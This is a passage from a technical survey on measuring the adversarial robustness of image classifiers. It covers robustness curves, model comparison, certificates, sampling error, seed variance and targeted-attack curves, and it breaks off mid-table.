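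Goodfellow had objected more generally in 2018 that masked gradients make CLEVER overestimate the distance. If a network first rounds its input pixel values, the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is close to zero and the score is as large as the method allows. Gradient-based attacks also fail on such a network, so the attack distance and the CLEVER score can roughly agree even when both are far too large. Their agreement therefore does not confirm either.

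CLEVER's developers replied later that year with an extension that replaces the masking step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This handles the rounding example, provided the evaluator knows which step masks the gradient and can approximate it well. The score is still an estimate from random samples, so a curve drawn from CLEVER scores cannot replace R̄.

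## Comparing models by their curves

The error rate at a single ε shows which of two classifiers is more robust at that perturbation size, but the order may differ at other sizes. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one ε, five for a few values, and five for many. Three of the last five dealt with randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for each input anyway.

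### Curves that cross

Risse and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test set to compare five networks that had the same small design but differed in their training. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one used a robust loss, which penalises a provable upper limit on the harm an attacker can do. The other two used margin regularisation, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The table gives the error rates under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit.

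| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training beats the robust loss by 5 points at 1/255, but loses by 11 points at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. All three perturbation sizes are common choices for CIFAR-10, so if a paper reports only one, which method looks better depends on the size chosen.

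These error rates come from attacks, so the true rates may be higher. To undo the reversal at 4/255, better attacks would have to add 11 points to the robust-loss curve there. The curve rises by about 4 points per 1/255 in this range, so its true height at 4/255 would have to equal its estimated height at almost 7/255. That would mean the att

distances were about 70 per cent too long. On Marro and Lombardi's small MNIST networks, PGD alone overestimated distances by 11 per cent on average, so the reversal is probably real, though nobody has proved it.

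Curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are a data set and two classifiers, A and B, such that A has the lower error at every size on the first list and B has the lower error at every size on the second. The proof places the inputs on a line, with one class far to the left and the other far to the right. A has its boundary near the left group, and B has its boundary near the right group. At the listed sizes, only the left group can cause errors for A and only the right group can cause errors for B, so one can shape the two curves separately.

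Model A can be more robust than model B at perturbation sizes 1 and 3 but less robust at sizes 2 and 4. This happens, for example, when two sevenths of the data lie at distance 1.5 from A's boundary and two sevenths at distance 3.5, while one seventh lies at distance 0.5 from B's boundary and two sevenths at distance 2.5.

| ε | R(ε) for A | R(ε) for B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/7 | A |
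| 2 | 2/7 | 1/7 | B |
| 3 | 2/7 | 3/7 | A |
| 4 | 4/7 | 3/7 | B |

The theorem shows that testing more perturbation sizes never rules out a crossing between the tested sizes, but not how often this happens with trained networks. The printed proof swaps the roles of the two classifiers and has a wrong index in the position of some inputs, but neither error affects the idea.

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank their 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten perturbation sizes ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five ranks as ε varied. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten defences moved by at least two ranks.

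Some of these rank changes reflect very small differences. At the leaderboard's ℓ2 size of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies between 64.2 and 67.3 per cent, so a change of about 3 points can move a network five places. Other crossings involve larger gaps. A network that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together has an error rate of 41 per cent at size 0.5, compared with 30 per cent for one that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes, but at larger ℓ2 sizes it has the lower error rate. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair that changed order above the leaderboard's ε, so most of the ℓ∞ rank changes must happen at smaller sizes.

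Two robustness curves can cross under one norm but not under another, even for linear classifiers. For example, the inputs (1, 0.7) and (2, −0.3), both with true label +1, lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary of the classifier sign(x₁) in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Both inputs lie at distance 1.20 from the boundary of sign(x₁ + x₂) in ℓ2, but only 0.85 in ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the second classifier is better at ε = 1.1 and worse at ε = 1.3. Under ℓ∞, it is never better. This is consistent with the same-shape theorem for linear classifiers, because switching norms stretches each classifier's curve by its own factor.

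Risse and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks. They compared two networks with margin regularisation, one for ℓ2 alone and the other for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together. The ℓ2 network was more robust to ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, but less robust to ℓ2 changes of 0.1.

### A bend near the training size

Training a network to resist changes up to a fixed size ε can alter the slope of its robustness curve near ε. Risse and colleagues plotted ℓ∞ curves for networks trained with both margin regularisation and adversarial training, using an ε of 0.1. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves changed slope near 0.1. They suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to the ε used in training. Training can achieve a low error at 0.1 by moving the decision boundary just beyond that distance from each image, which leaves many images vulnerable to a change of 0.11.

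The curve above the training size can reveal this, but a test at exactly that size cannot. A bend alone is still weak evidence of overfitting. The network may be more robust above 0.1 than one with a smooth curve, and only comparing the two curves can show whether it is.

### Reducing a curve to one number

Ranking models requires reducing each curve to a single number, which loses some of the curve's information. The table compares the classifier from the earlier five-input example with a second classifier on the same inputs.

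| Classifier | Boundary distances for inputs 1 to 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2, 3 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| Second | 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

The second classifier has the lower curve at every ε below 1 and twice the median distance. The first still has the higher mean, entirely because of the input at distance 3. The median, however, can miss large changes in individual distances. It would not change if that input's distance fell from 3 to 1.3.

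In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose comparing models by the perturbation size at which a share σ of the correctly classified inputs has become vulnerable. The user chooses σ, typically 0.05. They argue that practitioners find it easier to choose a tolerable failure rate than a value of ε. The comparison still depends on a chosen value, σ instead of ε, since two models with the same 5 per cent quantile can have very different curves beyond it. The margin also leaves out misclassified inputs, so a model that is wrong on 40 per cent of unaltered images can have a larger margin than one that is wrong on 5 per cent.

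The area under the falling curve, which equals the mean distance, avoids choosing either ε or σ. Scionis and colleagues use it for their Defense Optimality Index. For each input, they take the largest attack distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances define a "defense frontier", the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each input as the best real one. The index of a model is

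index = area under the model's falling curve / area under the defense frontier.

In the five-input example, the frontier distances are 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.2 and 3, with a mean of 1.38. The first classifier scores 1.04/1.38, or 75 per cent, and the second scores 72 per cent. Because every model has the same denominator, ranking by the index gives the same order as ranking by mean attack distance. Dividing by the frontier mean does add some information, though. For example, the best CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2 scored 82 per cent, so no single network was the most robust on every image.

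The index gives equal weight to every interval of ε up to the largest frontier distance, so using it involves an implicit choice about which perturbation sizes matter. The networks of Maini et al. and Wang et al. score 60.4 and 59.5 per cent under ℓ2, but their error rates at size 0.5 differ by 11 points. Scionis et al. acknowledge that the area does not show whether a defence is stronger at small or large sizes, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

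A good index under one norm also does not guarantee a good index under another. The network with the best ℓ∞ index on CIFAR-10, from Gowal and colleagues, ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2. The network with the best ℓ1 index, from Jiang and colleagues, ranked 16th under ℓ∞.

The index can also rise when attacks improve. More queries can only shorten a model's attack distances, but they may shorten the frontier's by a larger proportion. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, the index for Maini and colleagues' network rose from 60.8 per cent with 4,000 queries to 64.6 per cent with 12,000. The ranking of models was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for six of the eight combinations of norm and data set.

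Even a complete curve averages over all inputs. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distribution of verified distances on MNIST differed significantly between classes in most cases. Two networks with the same overall curve may therefore differ in which digits they classify robustly.

### The largest sizes worth comparing

A rising robustness curve indicates a fault in the classifier only while the changes to the input are small enough that the original label is still correct. To judge how small that is, Risse and colleagues measured inter-class distances, the distance from each example to the nearest example with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances under ℓ∞, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

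| Data set | Smallest inter-class distance | Half of it | A size in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

Every classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness once the perturbation size reaches half the inter-class distance. Risse and colleagues place the start of this conflict later, at about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, because an attacker can then turn an image of one class into an image of another. If two images with different labels are 0.27 apart, the point midway between them is 0.135 from each. The classifier can give this point only one label, so at least one of the two images has a boundary distance of 0.135 or less.

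The curve is still meaningful at 0.135, because one such pair among 10,000 images forces the error rate up by only a hundredth of a percentage point. More pairs conflict as ε grows. If a classifier labels every image in the data set correctly, its robustness curve must lie on or above the distribution of inter-class distances, because the classifier's decision boundary passes between each image and the nearest image of another class. The largest ℓ∞ inter-class distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.70, so such a classifier has an error rate of 1 at ε = 0.70.

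A stricter limit arises because an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, with every value at 0.5. The classifier gives that grey picture one label, so every image with a different true label becomes an error. With ten equally common classes, R(0.5) is at least 0.9 for any classifier, so comparing error rates at 0.5 is almost useless for judging the quality of a defence.

The smallest inter-class distance also depends on the number of images. Risse and colleagues obtained 3.61 under ℓ2 from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, obtained 2.75 from the whole training set. They also argue that half this distance is too large a limit. For each image, they found the closest blend of its nearest neighbours in another class. On CIFAR-10, the closest of these blends was only 0.578 away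 under ℓ2, well below half of 2.75. Most of the closest blends they inspected were strongly blurred, with no clearly recognisable object, so the original label was no longer clearly right.

This is uncomfortably close to the leaderboard's ℓ2 size of 0.5, but again it concerns only a few extreme cases. Of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, only 132 had a blend within half the smallest inter-class distance. None of these measurements gives one cut-off for all images, but they suggest that comparisons at the usual CIFAR-10 sizes are reasonable. They also suggest that an area summary that includes much larger perturbations partly rewards a classifier for keeping its label on images where that label is no longer correct.

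### Dropping a candidate early

Estimating a full curve for every new defence takes many queries. To use fewer when testing whether a candidate B improves on an established defence A, Scionis and colleagues propose running the full 12,000-query attacks on A, then starting with the 4,000-query version on B. Under their proposal, B is rejected if its error rate is already higher than A's at every ε.

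More queries can only increase B's estimated error rate. The rule therefore correctly predicts the result of running the same 12,000-query test on both networks. For one pair under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that B is less robust than A at every size. This does not follow, because A's estimated curve is also only a lower limit.

Suppose that at some ε the attacks break A on 30 per cent of inputs and B on 40 per cent, but the true error rates are 50 and 42 per cent. The rule rejects B, although B is more robust. This can happen if A masks its gradients.

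To establish the order of the true curves at ε, one needs an upper limit for A, which only a certificate provides. If B's attack error exceeds A's certified error, then

R_B(ε) ≥ R̂_B(ε) > R̄_A(ε) ≥ R_A(ε).

This settles the order for the tested inputs. For the whole range, the middle inequality must hold at every ε.

Such proofs are possible for networks with good certificates. The certified CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues has an error rate of at most 64.2 per cent at 8/255. All five networks in the table from Risse and colleagues have attack errors of at least 73 per cent at that size. If both groups tested the same images, the certified network is provably more robust at 8/255 than all five. But for most adversarially trained networks, verifiers prove almost nothing, so R̄_A is close to 1 and the condition cannot hold.

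Without a certificate, the size of the gap between attack errors is the best guide. In the example from Scionis and colleagues, A is Gowal and colleagues' network and B is Maini and colleagues' network. At 8/255, their attack errors are 33 and 64 per cent. If A were actually less robust than B, the attacks must have missed errors in A on more than 30 per cent of all the images. Across the networks that Scionis and colleagues held out, the 12,000-query attacks differed from AutoAttack by at most 4.8 points at a leaderboard size. Rejecting B is therefore sensible, though it would not be if the gap were only 2 points.

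Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting B if its area is much smaller than A's. This carries the same risk, and it could also mean rejecting B when B has the lower error at the sizes that matter to the user.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the difference at all sizes at once. If Rₙ is the curve for n randomly drawn inputs with known boundary distances, and R is the curve for the whole population, then for any t

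P( largest gap between Rₙ and R exceeds t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

| Inputs | 95% band for the whole curve | 95% limits at one ε where R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 points |

The band is wider than the limits for a single ε because it has to hold at every ε at once. But one can choose which ε to discuss after seeing the curve. The inequality makes no assumption about the curve's shape.

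The band around R̂ describes how far the attack distances in the sample may differ from those in the population, but it does not cover attack error. With 1,000 images, an attack therefore supports only the statement that R(ε) is at least R̂(ε) minus 4.3 points, at every ε. A certified curve similarly shows that R(ε) is at most R̄(ε) plus 4.3 points. Both statements hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence.

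Comparing two models by checking whether their bands overlap wastes information, because the models are usually tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Bosman, Berger and colleagues examined 12 MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* and generally found strong positive correlations between an image's distances in different networks, though the correlations were weaker for test images than for training images.

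A paired comparison counts only the images on which the models disagree. Suppose that at some ε, model A fails on 400 of 1,000 images and model B on 370. Both fail on 350 of the same images, so A alone fails on 50 and B alone on 20. The difference in error rates is 3 points. Treating the two results as independent gives 95 per cent confidence limits of about −1.3 and 7.3 points, so either model could have the lower attack error. The paired limits are 1.4 and 4.6 points, so B has the lower attack error. To compare whole curves, one can repeatedly resample the images, keeping both models' distances for each image together, and record how much the difference between the curves varies.

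Testing many pairs of defences can also produce false positives. Twenty defences form 190 pairs, so even if all 20 were equally robust, separate tests at the 5 per cent level would find nine or ten differences on average.

### Undecided inputs as censored data

A search for a boundary distance can end without an exact answer. The solver may time out after proving that an input is safe against perturbations up to some size, and the attacks may find no error. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because only a limit on its value is known. The same happens in medical research when a patient leaves a study alive, since researchers then know only a minimum survival time.

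Bosman and colleagues encountered many such cases because their verifiers ran out of time or memory. Their search method tests several values of ε in parallel and stops a run when another run's result makes it unnecessary. For example, a proof of safety at 0.02 also proves safety at 0.01. Even so, complete verification of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

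Leaving out the undecided inputs is risky. Suppose four inputs have exact distances of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the search for a fifth timed out after proving it safe up to 3. R(4) is then uncertain, because the fifth input's distance could be below or above 4.

| Treatment of the fifth input | R(4) |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.75 |
| Assume that it never fails | 0.60 |
| Assume that it fails just beyond 3 | 0.80 |
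| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 0.70 |

The second and third rows enclose the true value for this sample, as an attack and a certificate do. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool in medical studies, splits the censored input's weight equally among the inputs known to have longer distances, here those at 4 and 5. If an attack has also found an error for the undecided input, its distance lies in an interval, and a related method by Turnbull applies.

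Both estimates assume that a timeout gives no further information about an input's distance. This is doubtful for neural networks, because the inputs on which a solver times out may be systematically more or less robust than the rest. If they are, the estimates are wrong by an unknown amount. Each estimate is therefore a guess within the interval and can't replace it.

### Do the distances follow a known law?

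If boundary distances followed a standard distribution, a few inputs would be enough to determine the curve. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance is normally distributed, has only two parameters. With a median of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, its 5 per cent quantile is 0.02 · exp(−1.645 × 0.5), or 0.0088. Using such a model, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 images to identify reliably which of two networks had the larger robustness margin, compared with at least 200 without it.

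The evidence for a general law is mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed a normal distribution in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. They computed certified radii for 100 correctly classified images on each of 34 small networks, then applied a standard normality test. At the 5 per cent level, 25 networks passed and nine failed, whereas about two would be expected to fail if the radii were normal in all 34. The exact radii they computed for one of the networks also failed. A normal distribution cannot be exactly right anyway, because it allows negative distances.

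Bosman and colleagues found support for a log-normal distribution in 11 of their 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, and no significant difference between training and test images. After adversarial training, most of the distributions were not log-normal, and those of convolutional networks generally were not, whatever the training. A log-normal curve cannot reproduce a bend near the training ε like the one Risse and colleagues observed.

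Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one, because a test on 100 images can easily miss moderate departures from the assumed shape. The low quantiles that matter most for safety depend on the tail of the distribution, where 100 images provide only a few observations. For adversarially trained networks, which researchers most often want to compare, the observed curve with its band is safer than a fitted one.

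### Training the same network again

The comparisons so far are between individual trained networks. A claim that one training *method* is better requires more evidence, because retraining the same design with a different random seed gives a different network with a different curve.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measures how large this effect can be. It used ten small residual networks for MNIST and ten for recognising frost in pictures of Mars's surface, with only the seed differing within each group. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to five minutes on each of the first 100 test images, at several ℓ∞ perturbation sizes.

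| Data set and ε | Mean certified share | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. But the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

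Much of this spread comes from the steepness of the curve. The mean certified share falls by 59 points between 0.006 and 0.008, so a vertical spread of 29 points corresponds to a horizontal spread of about 0.001, or 14 per cent of ε. The seeds would look much more alike if the networks were compared by the perturbation size at which they reach a given error rate, rather than by their error rates at 0.007. The figures are also based on successful proofs, so they describe R̄ rather than R. A seed may make a network easier to verify without moving its decision boundary by a similar amount.

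The paper lists 11 publications on certified robustness that report no confidence intervals. Their largest reported improvements range from 2 to just under 10 points, less than the greatest standard deviation on either data set. This is a good reason to ask for repeated training runs, but it does not show that the 11 improvements are due to chance. The comparison uses the standard deviation at the ε where results vary most, and results for the publications' methods, data sets and sizes may vary much less. For the Mars pictures, the greatest standard deviation was not significantly larger than the largest improvement.

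Picking the best seed does not reliably solve this problem. When the experimenters split the 100 images into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher on MNIST, but at between 0.31 and 0.83 on the Mars pictures. The experimenters interpret the low correlations to mean that lucky seeds fail to generalise. The low correlations may also reflect the small number of images, since with 50 in each half, chance alone can produce differences of several points.

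The number of seeds needed depends on how much the error varies between them. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks with each of two methods and compares the average error at one ε. If the standard deviation between seeds is 6 points, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the averages is about ±5.5 points. If the standard deviation is 29 points, the interval is about ±27 points. Testing more images would not narrow either interval by much, because the variation comes from the training runs.

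## Defining the curve for a chosen wrong label

An ordinary robustness curve counts every wrong label as a success for the attacker, but many attackers want a particular one. Someone who alters a handwritten cheque gains far more if the bank's software reads a 1 as a 9 than if it reads it as a 2. Göpfert and colleagues left the curve for such targeted attacks undefined. Researchers have since defined several error rates for targeted attacks, which differ in which inputs are counted and how the target label is chosen.

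### The targeted distance

Fix a norm and a label t. The targeted distance from an input x to t is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier output t:

d_t(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) = t }.

The distance is zero if the classifier already outputs t, and infinite if no allowed change produces t. The true label y only determines which labels count as wrong and does not appear in the formula.

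A change causes an error exactly when it produces one of the wrong labels. The boundary distance is therefore the smallest targeted distance over all the wrong labels:

D(x, y) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x).

Taking the minimum over all labels other than f(x) instead gives the distance to the nearest change of prediction, which underlies the margin curve. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner similarly describe an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the closest result.

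The five inputs from the earlier examples might have these targeted distances in a problem with three labels, a, b and c:

| Input | True label | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (classified as b) | a | – | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | a | – | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | b | 0.5 | – | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | b | 1.2 | – | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | c | 4 | 3 | – | 3 |

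### Which inputs to count

If a photograph shows a truck, the label "truck" is not an error, so a curve for the target "truck" should leave that photograph out. Including it would put it at distance zero. With ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, the curve would then start near 0.1 without any attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, leave out the inputs of class t, and so does the per-target curve:

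T_t(ε) = P( d_t(x) ≤ ε, given that y ≠ t ).

Inputs that the classifier already mistakes for t have distance zero, so T_t(0) is their share. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also leave these inputs out of their experiments and report a success rate, which equals (T_t(ε) − T_t(0)) / (1 − T_t(0)) for a perfect attack. They consider the difference negligible for accurate classifiers. With K equally common labels, T_t(0) averages R(0) / (K − 1) over all targets, because each misclassified input counts towards only one target. This average is 0.02 per cent for 1,000 labels and an ordinary error rate of 20 per cent. For a ten-label classifier with an error rate of 46 per cent, like the certified CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier, it is 5 per cent, which is large enough to matter.

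The classifier may also assign an input a third label, neither the true one nor the target. For example, input 1 belongs to class a, but the classifier labels it b. This input counts toward the ordinary curve at every ε, but toward the per-target curve for c only from ε = 0.9, because an attacker who wants c still has to change it by that much.

Some researchers count such inputs differently. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets all certified radii to zero when the prediction is wrong, so input 1 would count as a failure against c from the start. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) measures the share of targeted adversarial examples that the classifier still assigns to the original class. A change aimed at c that produces b therefore counts against the defence, although the attacker missed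 the target. Both conventions make sense if every error is harmful, but neither measures how hard it is to reach t.

Another option is to give misclassified inputs negative distances. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does this for the ordinary boundary, with a magnitude equal to the size of the smallest change that would correct the prediction. This extends the curve to the left of zero and leaves it unchanged for ε ≥ 0. A per-target curve could do the same with the smallest change that would remove the label t.

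### Which label the attacker wants

Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks with three ways of choosing the target. The "average case" draws a wrong label at random, the "best case" takes the wrong label that was easiest to reach for each input, and the "worst case" takes the hardest. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. The best case gives the boundary distance and hence the ordinary curve. The other two give new curves, which the table lists with those for a fixed target.

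| Curve | Height at ε | Attacker it describes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-to-target, S_st | Share of inputs of class s with d_t ≤ ε | Wants one particular confusion, such as a 1 read as a 9 | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues |
| Per-target, T_t | Share of inputs outside class t with d_t ≤ ε | Wants the same output for every input, such as any face recognised as one employee | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, with different class weights |
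| Random-target, A | Probability that a wrong label drawn at random lies within ε | Has a goal unrelated to the input | Carlini and Wagner's average case, turned into a curve here |
| Hardest-target, H | Share of inputs with every wrong label within ε | Must be able to produce any wrong label on demand | Carlini and Wagner's worst case, turned into a curve here |
| Ordinary, R | Share of inputs with at least one wrong label within ε | Gains from any error | Göpfert and colleagues |

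(The curve A(ε) is unrelated to the attack distance A(x, y) of the earlier sections.)

With K labels there are K(K − 1) source-to-target curves, which makes 90 for ten labels and 999,000 for 1,000. Averaging them requires a choice of weights. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues weight every source class equally, to separate the geometry from the class frequencies, while the per-target curve in the table weights every input equally. The two agree when all classes are equally common but can differ otherwise. For example, one of the paper's data sets contains 17,411 AI-generated pictures, labelled by the system that made them, and two of the ten systems supply about half of the pictures. When the target is one of the other eight, these two systems account for 53 per cent of the pictures to attack but only 22 per cent of the weight in the equal-class average.

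"Worst case" also has more than one meaning. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use it for the single target class that is hardest to reach overall, whereas Carlini and Wagner choose the hardest label separately for each input. In the five-input example, the hardest target class at ε = 1 is a, with T_a(1) = 1/3. The hardest-target curve, which uses each input's own hardest label, has a higher value, 0.4, at the same ε. It counts inputs 1 and 2, whose wrong labels all lie within 1, while the per-target curve for a leaves them out because they belong to class a.

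### How the curves are related

The following inequalities are derived here from the definitions. For a given input and ε, let N be the number of wrong labels within distance ε. The ordinary curve is the share of inputs with N ≥ 1, the hardest-target curve is the share with N = K − 1, and the random-target curve is the average of N / (K − 1). Write [·] for 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. Since N is a whole number between 0 and K − 1, every input satisfies

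[N = K − 1] ≤ N / (K − 1) ≤ [N ≥ 1] ≤ N.

Averaging over the inputs gives

H(ε) ≤ A(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ (K − 1) · A(ε).

The argument makes no assumption about the classifier, the norm or the data. For the five inputs, K − 1 is 2:

| ε | H(ε) | A(ε) | R(ε) | 2 · A(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
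| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

R equals (K − 1) · A when no input has more than one wrong label within reach, as at ε = 0 and ε = 0.5. H, A and R are equal when each input has either all of its wrong labels within reach or none, as at ε = 2. With only two labels, they are equal at every ε.

With 1,000 labels, A can be as small as R/999, so a random-target error rate of 0.1 per cent could correspond to an ordinary error rate anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. The two curves can also rank classifiers differently. Suppose that, at some ε, one ten-label classifier has exactly one wrong label within reach on 40 per cent of inputs, and another has all nine within reach on 10 per cent. The first classifier has a lower random-target error rate (4.4 per cent against 10 per cent), even though its ordinary error rate is four times as high.

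Per-target curves limit the ordinary curve more directly. Let v_t be the share of inputs whose true label is not t. An input counted by R has at least one wrong label within reach, so the union bound gives

max over t of v_t · T_t(ε) ≤ R(ε) ≤ sum over t of v_t · T_t(ε).

At ε = 1 in the example, the three products are 0.2 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.4 for c, so R lies between 0.4 and 1; its actual value is 0.6. If there are ten equally common labels and every per-target curve is at most 1 per cent at some ε, the ordinary error rate at that ε is at most 9 per cent. The upper limit is the same as before because the sum of the products equals (K − 1) · A.

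### Beating the true label is not enough

To cause an error, it is enough that some label overtakes the true one. To produce a chosen label t, the score of t must be higher than all the others. Three scores on a line show the difference. The input is a single number x, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest of

a: 0,  b: x − 1,  c: 2x − 4.

At x = 0 the scores of a, b and c are 0, −1 and −4, so the classifier outputs a. As x increases, b overtakes a at x = 1. The scores of a and c tie at x = 2, but b is ahead of both there with a score of 1, and c overtakes b only beyond x = 3. The targeted distances are therefore 1 for b and 3 for c.

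If the score of c is instead 0.5x − 2, c ties with a at x = 4, where both score 0 and b scores 3. Label a scores higher than c to the left of 4, and b does to the right. Label c therefore never has the highest score, so its targeted distance is infinite even though it ties with a at distance 4.

The pairwise distance to t is the size of the smallest change that lifts t's score above the true label's. Any change that produces t must do this, so the pairwise distance is never more than d_t. Leaving exact ties aside, the smallest pairwise distance over all wrong labels equals the boundary distance, because the prediction changes as soon as any other label's score exceeds the true label's. In the example, the pairwise distance to c is 2 with the original c and 4 with the new one, in each case less than d_c. The pairwise distance to the other wrong label is 1 in both cases, which is the correct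 boundary distance.

For linear scores in more dimensions, the inputs that receive a given label form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. *DeepFool* (2015) computes the untargeted distance as the distance from the input to the nearest face of its own polyhedron. A targeted attack has to move the input into the polyhedron of the target label t, whose nearest point may be a corner where several faces meet. Finding that point means minimising ‖δ‖ subject to K − 1 linear inequalities, one for each label whose score must be lower than t's. A computer can solve this problem efficiently, but no single formula that compares two labels gives the answer.

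### Why a targeted curve may level off below 1

Labels that never win can also occur in real networks. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) examines language and translation models, whose labels are the entries of a large vocabulary. Their last layer computes a linear score for each entry from a list of features. A bottleneck in this layer can leave some entries unable to win, whatever the feature values, but such entries turned out to be rare. A label can also be unreachable for other reasons, such as winning only for pixel values outside the permitted range. In the original three-score example, c would be unreachable if x had to stay between 0 and 2.5.

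When an attacker may change the whole picture, the distance to a target label t is either finite for every input or infinite for every input. If the network assigns t to at least one permitted picture, the attacker can replace any input with that picture, so every distance is finite and the per-target curve eventually reaches 1. If the network never assigns t, every distance is infinite and the curve is zero throughout.

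The random-target curve A includes both reachable and unreachable labels. If the network never predicts u of its K labels, and all classes are equally common in the data, A levels off at 1 − u/K. With three labels, one of them unreachable, this is 2/3. H levels off at 1/K if one label is unreachable, because all wrong labels are reachable only for inputs of that class. If two or more labels are unreachable, H is zero everywhere.

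A per-target curve can also level off between 0 and 1, but only if the permitted changes depend on the input. For example, an attacker who may only put a sticker on part of a traffic sign might be able to produce the label "speed limit" on some photographs, while no sticker would produce it on others. The curve then levels off at the share of photographs where some sticker works.

### Why the norms no longer give the same shape

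The same-shape theorem for two-class linear classifiers does not carry over to three labels. To see it fail, take inputs with two coordinates and the scores

a: 1 − x₁,  b: 1 − x₂,  c: 0.

The points (−1, 4) and (−1, 0) both have true label a, and the classifier gets both right.

| Input | Distance | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 4) | Boundary distance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | Boundary distance | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
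| (−1, 4) | Targeted distance to c | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | Targeted distance to c | 3 | 2.236 | 2 |

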